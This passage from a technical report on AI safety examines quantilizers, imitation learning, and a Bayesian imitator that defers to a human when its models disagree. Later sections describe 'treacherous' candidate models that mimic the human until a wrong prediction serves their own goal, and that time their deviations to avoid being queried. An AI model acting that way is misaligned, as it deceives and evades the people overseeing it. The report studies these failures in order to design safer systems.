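| Average number of disasters | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The average is the same in both columns, so if harms add up, reuse adds no expected harm. Reuse is much safer if the designers can stop the system after the first disaster. It is worse if thousands of copies act at the same time, or if 10,000 disasters together do more than 10,000 times the harm of one. A human who acted independently a million times would essentially never take x 10,000 times, so the human's expected cost gives no useful limit on harms caused only by the combination of those actions. This is the earlier problem of what counts as one action, but here it arises even if the system doesn't select over several steps.

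### What Carey's recordings can support

In his experiments, Carey selected among recordings of people before training a network, which comes close to selecting among real human answers. If the system had replayed a recording from the top fraction, the averaged guarantee with M = 1 would have applied, at least for the recordings' starting conditions. But the trained network played instead, and the proof doesn't extend to it.

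The datasets were also small for such strict selection. The top 1% of recordings is about 38 runs of the hopping robot, nine of the car and four games of pinball. Stricter selection should raise the stated score, but in pinball the score showed no clear trend as q fell, perhaps because four games were too few for a network to learn from. The human distribution was also narrow. Carey made all the car recordings himself, and he and one student volunteer made the hopping robot recordings in about four hours.

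The hopping robot also shows how easily an imitator can violate the ratio bound. At each moment the player could push each of three joints fully one way, fully the other way, or not at all. The network predicted the probability of each choice, and the system applied the average push. If the network predicted a 60% chance of a forward push and a 40% chance of none, the robot pushed forward with 0.6 of full force, which no player could have done. The ratio of the imitator's probability to the human's was therefore infinite for such pushes.

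Yet this was the task in which quantilizing worked best. When the ratio bound is violated, the human's record no longer limits how bad the result could be, but the result won't necessarily be bad.

### Estimating the ratio with a classifier or a bet

Designers who want to keep a trained network could try to measure its ratio, γ̂(x)/γ(x), with a second network. They would train this classifier to distinguish human actions from imitator actions, using equal numbers of each. The best possible classifier gives action x a probability of γ̂(x)/(γ̂(x) + γ(x)) of coming from the imitator. Dividing this by the probability that x came from the human gives the ratio. For a ratio of a million, the classifier would have to output 0.999999 instead of, say, 0.999, and it could learn the difference only from human examples of x.

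The betting game from the discussion of Taylor's proposal can expose a bad imitator. Suppose the imitator takes x one time in a thousand and x is absent from a million demonstrations. The human's probability of taking x is then at most about three in a million, so the imitator's probability is at least about 330 times the human's. A bettor who names x will soon make money at any odds below that ratio. For the bet to be fair, the bettor must name x before seeing the demonstrations that settle it, because any long record lacks some actions by chance.

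Failing to find a winning bet proves much less. The bettor can show that the ratio exceeds 3 at an action absent from the demonstrations only if the imitator's probability of that action is above about nine in a million. An imitator just below that level would pass. If the absent action is the one that costs 100 million, and the utility function ranks it first, a 0.01-quantilizer has an expected cost of about 90,000. A true ratio bound of 3 would have guaranteed at most 30. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) describes black-box privacy tests with the same limitation, which can disprove a privacy claim but not prove it. The tests run a program up to millions of times, looking for a set of outputs that violates the claimed limit.

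Kitazawa (2025), in *Bounds on Lp Errors in Density Ratio Estimation via f-Divergence Loss Functions*, calculates how accurate a learned estimate of the ratio can be. The error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), where d is the number of dimensions of the data and N is the number of samples in the smaller of the two datasets. Unlimited samples from the imitator therefore can't compensate for having too few from the human. Halving the error takes about a thousand times as many samples in ten dimensions, and about 10^15 times as many in fifty.

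For every error measure stricter than the plain average, the lower bound on the error also contains a term that grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the two distributions. In Kitazawa's experiments with five-dimensional data, the average error rose only mildly as the divergence increased from 1 to 14, while the stricter measures rose steeply. A good imitator has a small KL divergence from the human, so the number of dimensions is probably the greater obstacle here.

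These results concern errors averaged over a distribution, but the cost bound depends on the worst error. Suppose the estimated ratio is correct everywhere except at x, where the estimate is 1 and the true ratio is a million. The human takes x one time in a billion, so the average error over human actions is only 0.001. The root mean square error is 32, and the corresponding measure based on cubes is 1,000. These stricter measures would reveal the mistake, but designers would need human demonstrations of x to calculate them from samples.

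Kitazawa also assumes that the log of the ratio changes by at most L per unit of distance, over a region of limited size. Like Gorla and colleagues' assumption, this bounds the ratio by itself. Both distributions add up to 1, so the ratio is at most 1 somewhere in the region, and therefore at most e^(L × width) throughout it. Designers who could justify a small L would already have their M. If they can't justify one, the classifier's estimate has no guarantee at the rare actions for which they need it.

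### Are people random enough to quantilize?

So far, this report has treated the human distribution as fixed but hard to measure. Some online discussions of quantilizers question whether it is fixed. Given enough information about a person and their situation, a predictor may assign almost all the probability to one action. If the imitator is that accurate, the quantilizer has no real choice of actions. A less accurate imitator gives other actions some probability, but those probabilities reflect the learning algorithm more than the person.

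Suppose that in one exact situation a person takes a certain action 999,999 times in a million, and the imitator gives that action a probability of 99.9%. The imitator is then a thousand times too likely to do something else. If every other action has higher utility, a 0.001-quantilizer never takes the person's usual action. It samples only from the remaining 0.1% of the imitator's probability, which is mostly imitation error. With a perfect imitator, the same quantilizer would take the usual action 99.9% of the time, which would be safe but hardly an improvement on imitation.

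People could deliberately randomize, but it isn't obvious how they should. One reply is that designers could vary the circumstances and collect the different actions that result, since much of human behaviour depends on what a person happens to think of, not on a considered rejection of the alternatives. They could change the order of the options in a list, make the room slightly warmer, or have the person think of a few random words first. Some of these changes would make decisions worse. For instance, a person deciding whether to wear a jacket shouldn't base that decision on an artificially warm room.

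The reply replaces the human distribution in one exact situation with an average over many similar situations. The theorem still holds for this new base distribution, but its cost bound now depends on the expected cost of people's behaviour across all of those situations. Ordinary variation seems fairly safe, because existing accident records already average over tired and rested people, warm and cold rooms, and different orders of options. Those records are evidence about this kind of mixture, not about one person in a precisely described state. There would be no such records for unusual variations chosen because they produce more diverse behaviour.

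The guarantee for the best of n answers also holds if we vary the circumstances of real people, but it is then relative to the varied human distribution instead of the original one. A learned imitator would have to predict how people behave in each variation, often without demonstrations of it. Much of the added diversity could then come from the imitator's errors, which was the objection.

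## Can an imitator that underestimates probabilities supply the guarantee?

An ordinary Bayesian imitator can make a rare action much more likely than the human does, and a finite record cannot rule this out. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda describe a Bayesian imitator that instead gives each action too little probability. With the remaining probability, it asks the human to act.

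### Taking the lowest estimate

Like an ordinary Bayesian imitator, this one keeps a weighted list of candidate models of the human. It updates the weights only on the human's actions, since its own actions are not evidence about the human.

1. The imitator ranks the models by current weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designers choose.
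2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any kept model gives, and takes the action with that probability.
3. If the kept models disagree, these lowest probabilities add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, θ, the imitator asks the human, who then acts.

Suppose the imitator has kept two models of a clerk. The careful model, which is correct, has three quarters of the weight, and the hasty model has the other quarter.

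| Action | Careful model (correct) | Hasty model | Imitator acts alone | Total, with the clerk's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check and pay | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Send back to supplier | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.228 |
| Pay unchecked | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.012 |

The lowest probabilities add up to 0.80, so the imitator asks the clerk the remaining 20% of the time. An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average the two models and pay unchecked with probability 0.75 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.0325, more than three times the clerk's probability.

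The lowest of several estimates can't exceed the correct one if the correct one is among them. So while the correct model is in the kept set, the probability that the imitator takes any given action on its own is at most the probability that the human would take it, and the ratio bound M for these actions is 1. The imitator doesn't need to know which model is correct. If the hasty model were correct, the same three probabilities would still be at or below the clerk's.

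The last column is slightly less favourable because the clerk may also pay unchecked when the imitator asks, which adds 0.20 × 0.01 to the total. In general, an action's total probability is at most 1 + θ times the human's, so it is never more than twice as high.

This approach also works when no realistic record can distinguish a clerk who never pays without checking from one who does so one time in a billion. If the kept set contains a model of each, then on its own the imitator never pays without checking, which is safe whichever clerk it is imitating.

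### Keeping the correct model in the set

The guarantee depends on the correct model staying in the set. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* proves that this model has at most an α/w chance of ever dropping out, where w is its prior weight. If w is one in a million and the designers accept a 1% chance of failure, α has to be at most one in 100 million.

The result follows because the inverse of the correct model's weight never rises on average, as michaelcohen (2021) mentions in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, an Alignment Forum discussion of the work. This inverse starts at 1/w, and a positive quantity that never rises on average has a chance of at most α/w of ever reaching 1/α. Until it does, the correct model's weight stays above α, which keeps the model in the set because the weights sum to 1.

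Designers don't know w, because they don't know which model is correct, and the paper gives no general method for estimating w. In the discussion below *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Koen Holtman shows what can happen if α is too large. He imagines ten billion candidates with equal weight. All of them predict the same actions until the human is distracted, and then all but the correct one predict an action that kills the human. With α = 1/10,000, the imitator keeps only 10,000 of the tied candidates, so the correct one has a one-in-a-million chance of being among them. If it isn't, the imitator kills the human, who can no longer answer questions. With α below one in ten billion, the imitator keeps every candidate, and the correct model's disagreement makes it ask the human instead.

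However, a small α makes the imitator less useful. There can be up to 1/α kept models, which is 100 million in the earlier example, and if even one of them gives an excellent plan zero probability, the imitator will never propose that plan by itself.

### A quantilizer that can ask

A quantilizer can use these lowest probabilities as its base distribution even though they don't add up to 1. This is an inference from Cohen's two papers, which apply the idea to other agents. The quantilizer selects from the top q of this distribution as usual. If the probabilities of all the actions add up to less than q, it assigns the missing share to asking the human.

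Each action that the quantilizer chooses has a probability of at most 1/q times its lowest estimate, and therefore at most 1/q times the human's probability. If the quantilizer never asks, Taylor's original bound holds for the human distribution, with no factor for imitation error. If it asks with probability r, the human's answers add r times the human's expected cost, so

E[c] ≤ (1/q + r) × E_γ[c].

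At q = 0.01 the factor is at most 101 instead of 100.

Suppose paying unchecked costs the clerk's employer 100, so the clerk's expected cost is 1, and the utility function ranks paying unchecked first and sending back second. A 0.1-quantilizer that uses the lowest estimates pays unchecked 0.01/0.1 = 10% of the time. Its expected cost is 10, exactly the limit for the human distribution. If it used the ordinary Bayesian average instead, it would pay unchecked 32.5% of the time and have an expected cost of 32.5.

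The difference is much larger for the first foreign invoice in the earlier Bayesian example. Under the correct model, the clerk almost always checks it, while under a rival with a thousandth of the weight, the clerk always pays it unchecked. If α is small enough to keep both models, the lowest probability either one assigns is zero for checking and one in a billion for paying unchecked. A 0.01-quantilizer therefore pays the invoice unchecked one time in ten million and otherwise asks the clerk.

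This quantilizer queries the human much less often than the imitator would. At q = 0.01, it does so only if the kept models agree on less than 1% of the total probability. It therefore learns much less, because only the human's actions change the models' weights. The cost bound still holds, but good actions that the models disagree about may stay underestimated for a long time. Designers could have it occasionally query the human at random to collect more evidence.

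M also stays at 1 for long plans, because the lowest probability at every step is at most the human's, and so is the product of those probabilities. With an ordinary imitator, a ratio of 1.01 at each step could grow to 145 over 500 steps. But if 1% of the probability is missing at each step, the plans' total probability after 500 steps is only 0.99^500, or 0.0066. A 0.01-quantilizer that ranks whole plans would then choose its own plan 66% of the time and ask the human for one 34% of the time.

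Cohen and colleagues address the failure of ordinary Bayesian imitators by proving a parallel result for agents with a KL limit. If the correct model is in the kept set, any policy within a given KL divergence of the lowest estimates is within the same divergence of the human policy. This follows because lowering the probabilities in the denominator of a KL divergence can only raise it. In particular, the agent can never do anything that the human would never do. Sometimes no policy is close enough to the lowest estimates, so the agent must be allowed not to act. Cohen and colleagues suggest giving interrupted sequences a utility of zero, which rewards the agent for acting whenever its limit permits.

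The theorem makes the limit as good as one relative to the human, but no better, so it doesn't rule out the agent in the earlier example, which takes a one-in-a-billion action about a quarter of the time.

### How often does the imitator ask?

An imitator that always asked would be perfectly safe and of no use, so the number of questions matters. For the imitator without selection, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* proves that

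E[sum of θ³ over all steps] ≤ K × α^(−3) × (24/w + 12),

where K is the number of possible actions. The cube appears because of how the imitator learns. A standard Bayesian argument limits the sum of squared disagreements over the steps that supply evidence. The imitator gets evidence only when it asks, which happens with probability θ, so the square becomes a cube.

If the sum of cubes is finite, questions become rarer but may never stop. For example, if θ is 1/√t at step t, the cubes add up to 2.6 over an infinite lifetime, but the imitator asks about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and another 2,000 in the next three million.

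The limit is also extremely high. With three actions, w at one in a million and α at one in 100 million, it is about 7 × 10^31. The sum of cubes can't exceed the number of steps, so the theorem rules out nothing until the imitator has taken about 7 × 10^31 steps. If α is a fixed fraction of w, the limit grows roughly as 1/w⁴. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call this dependence a weakness and don't know whether a better proof could reduce it.

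In the paper's toy example, the imitator did far better than its guarantee. It stood in for a travel agency employee who tells a restaurant team what each of three clients wants that evening, as four yes-or-no features. Clients differed in how often they wanted each feature, and they quit if the recommendations clearly failed to match their preferences. The imitator had about half a million candidate models, including the correct one, and α was 10^−14. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked an average of 487 questions per run, and no client quit. No client needed a restaurant on most steps, so the questions amounted to about 4% of the roughly 12,000 real requests per run. If the candidates started with equal weights, the theorem would have allowed a sum of cubes of about 2 × 10^50.

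### Rare events over a lifetime

At any single step, the imitator at most doubles the probability of a rare action. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also wanted to limit the probability of a bad event over many steps, without assuming a maximum cost. They argue that an event that people keep extremely rare may be arbitrarily bad, so raising its probability from one in a billion to 1% should worry us much more than raising another event's probability from 1% to 2%. Their result assumes that the environment and the human respond to an action the same way whether the imitator or the human chose it.

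The total ratio for a particular history is at most the product of 1 + θ over its steps, but the theorem on questions limits θ only on average. A very rare event might happen only when the imitator asks much more than usual, perhaps during a long run of unfamiliar situations, and then the product can be very large. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* therefore gives no fixed limit on the ratio for a whole lifetime. It proves only a polylogarithmic upper limit on the event's probability under the imitator, which eventually falls in proportion to 1/(log 1/p)³, where p is the event's probability under the human. If p is already tiny, squaring it lowers this limit by a factor of only about eight.

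This is far too weak for a useful cost bound. Let s be the right-hand side of the bound on questions. Solving the inequality in the proof shows that the limit over t steps is below 1 only if p is below e^(−(t²s)^(1/3)). In a very easy case with two actions, 100 steps, a correct model that starts with half the weight, and α = 0.05, the event's probability under the human would have to be less than one in 10^923 for the limit to be below 1. Even then, the theorem covers only the case in which the correct model stays in the set, which is guaranteed to have a probability of at least 90% here.

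The weakness arises because the imitator keeps acting after it asks a question. If it instead stopped for good the first time it would have asked, every history it completed would be at most as probable as under the human. M would then be 1 for its whole lifetime, though that lifetime might be short.

### The debate over questions

The comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* are mostly about how many questions such a system must ask. The title refers to the worry that a candidate model may itself be a program with a goal, which predicts the human correctly until a wrong prediction would serve that goal. The commenters call these models treacherous.

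Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described a hard case for imitating a human who always does the same thing in the same situation. There are N candidate models of the human, one of them correct, and N decisions. At each decision, a different model's prediction differs from all the others'. At one of these decisions, that model is the correct one, and the others all predict a catastrophic action. The imitator can't distinguish that decision from the rest, so it has to ask the human every time, and a typical answer eliminates only one model. The number of questions therefore grows as 1/w. A million equally weighted models would require about a million questions, whereas the total prediction error of an ordinary Bayesian imitator grows only with the logarithm of the number of models.

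michaelcohen, the paper's first author, agreed that the algorithm can't do better than this in the worst case and noted that his own bound is worse. But he found the case implausible as a description of the whole learning process. Most wrong models would fail early and in large groups, so each answer would eliminate a substantial share of them. The paper makes a similar suggestion, that designers first let the human act for many steps and treat the resulting weights as the new prior. Only models that predict well and err at rare, chosen moments would remain. The number of further questions would then depend on how much weight the treacherous models have compared with the correct one.

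Christiano thought this ratio could still be unworkably large. For models a trillion bits long, he would not be surprised if the correct one needed 100 bits more than an effective treacherous one, which would make the ratio 2^100, or about 10^30. Cohen guessed that the correct model would be shorter, because a treacherous model has to work out what the human would do and also decide when to deviate. Christiano replied that a program can be shorter than one of its parts, because a short program may generate a long one, such as a detailed simulation of a human, and then run it.

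Cohen and Christiano also disagreed about whether treacherous models would err at different times, which would force the most questions. Cohen argued that no model gains by using its one deviation just to wear down the human's patience for the other models. He argued that many would instead deviate at the same important moments, so a single answer would eliminate all of those models. Christiano replied that competent models would avoid moments when the system is almost certain to ask. Neither had a proof of how the models would behave.

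Christiano also expected that keeping the imitator's probability of catastrophe to at most 1 + ε times the human's would require a number of questions that grows at least as fast as 1/ε. This matters when many imitations contribute to one result. If a million of them each contribute a factor of 1 + ε, keeping the total factor below 2.8 requires an ε of about one in a million, and so at least on the order of a million questions. Cohen thought a guarantee of this form was achievable but had not proved one. His closest bound included a constant factor of about 40 and depended on the prior weight of the truth. He was 75% confident that this shortfall came from the proof and not the algorithm.

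Vanessa Kosoy, who had earlier proposed a similar scheme for reinforcement learning, sketched an algorithm that makes fewer queries. It assumes two actions, deterministic models, a known lower limit w on the correct model's prior weight, and a known upper limit b on the total weight of the treacherous models. At each step, it adds up the prior weights of the surviving models that predict each action. If one action leads by more than b, or no surviving model predicts the other, the system takes the leading action. Otherwise it makes a query. A lead of more than b means that the honest models alone would give that action more weight.

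When the system asks, the two actions have nearly equal support, so the answer eliminates about half the remaining weight. After roughly log₂(1/b) questions, the remaining weight is close to b. Each later answer eliminates at least one model of weight w or more, so the system can ask about b/w more questions. If b is one in a thousand and w is one in a million, the total is about 1,010 questions instead of a million.

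Christiano accepted that this settled the question for Bayesian predictors and deterministic humans. A quantilizer needs a human whose actions vary, and for such humans he expected the number to grow as (b/w)², which is a million in this example. Cohen was less sure that the result would extend easily to them, because error probabilities that shrink towards zero can still add up to infinity.

Kosoy's rule also assumes that any prediction from the honest models is safe. She pointed out that a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each one comes from a different harmless model. Her rule therefore doesn't replace the lowest estimate in a quantilizer's cost bound. An imitator that follows it can take an action that most honest models predict but the human would never take, which makes the ratio of the imitator's probability to the human's infinite.

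All these schemes assume that asking is safe. A car that stops to ask in fast traffic may cause an accident. Christiano also worried that many systems might stop to ask at the same moment.

### If no candidate is correct

The theorems assume realizability, meaning that the list of candidates contains the human's exact distribution. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that this is often unrealistic and leave approximate models to later work. They think it plausible that the imitator will rarely cause a bad event if the best available model rarely does.

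Part of that hope is easy to justify. Suppose that for every action, at least one kept model assigns a probability no more than M times the human's. Then the lowest estimate is also at most M times the human's, and the quantilizer's cost bound holds with M/q in place of 1/q, apart from the small addition for asking. This condition is weaker than requiring one model to satisfy the ratio bound for every action, because different models can cover different actions.

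But nothing guarantees that the necessary models stay in the set. Bayesian weighting favors models with low log loss, and the only model that gives a dangerous action a low enough probability can have a slightly higher log loss than its rivals. If its loss is higher by 0.001 per human action, then after 100,000 actions its weight relative to the best rival has typically fallen by a factor of e^100, or about 10^43. Unless α is below roughly 10^-43, the imitator discards the model. More evidence makes this problem worse, though it does no harm if the correct model is in the list.

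The imitator is also impractical to compute. If the list consists of all programs that run within a certain time, the imitator is computable in principle, but no real system could run and compare them all. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody knew how to approximate the method efficiently, and that no state-of-the-art language model had been trained this way.

An obvious substitute is to train several neural networks and take the lowest probability any of them gives. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* reports that in similar earlier robotics work, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019) handed control to the demonstrator when an ensemble of imitators disagreed, and found that this made their imitator more robust. Their environments restarted after each attempt, so no mistake was permanent.

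For rare disasters, it matters whether the networks make the same mistakes. If each of five networks has an independent one-in-ten chance of badly overestimating some dangerous action, all five will do so only one time in 100,000. If their errors are identical, the chance is still one in ten, and the networks never disagree, so nothing prompts the system to ask. In the discussion below *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Kosoy suggested making the networks more varied by using different random starting points or adding noise to training. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, replied that networks from the same training process tend to behave very similarly, and probably more so as they get larger. Cohen agreed that an ensemble's errors may be correlated and claimed a solution only for ideal Bayesian reasoning. Three years later, Cohen and colleagues were still reluctant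 to recommend ensembles where a catastrophe is possible, unless someone has a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities.
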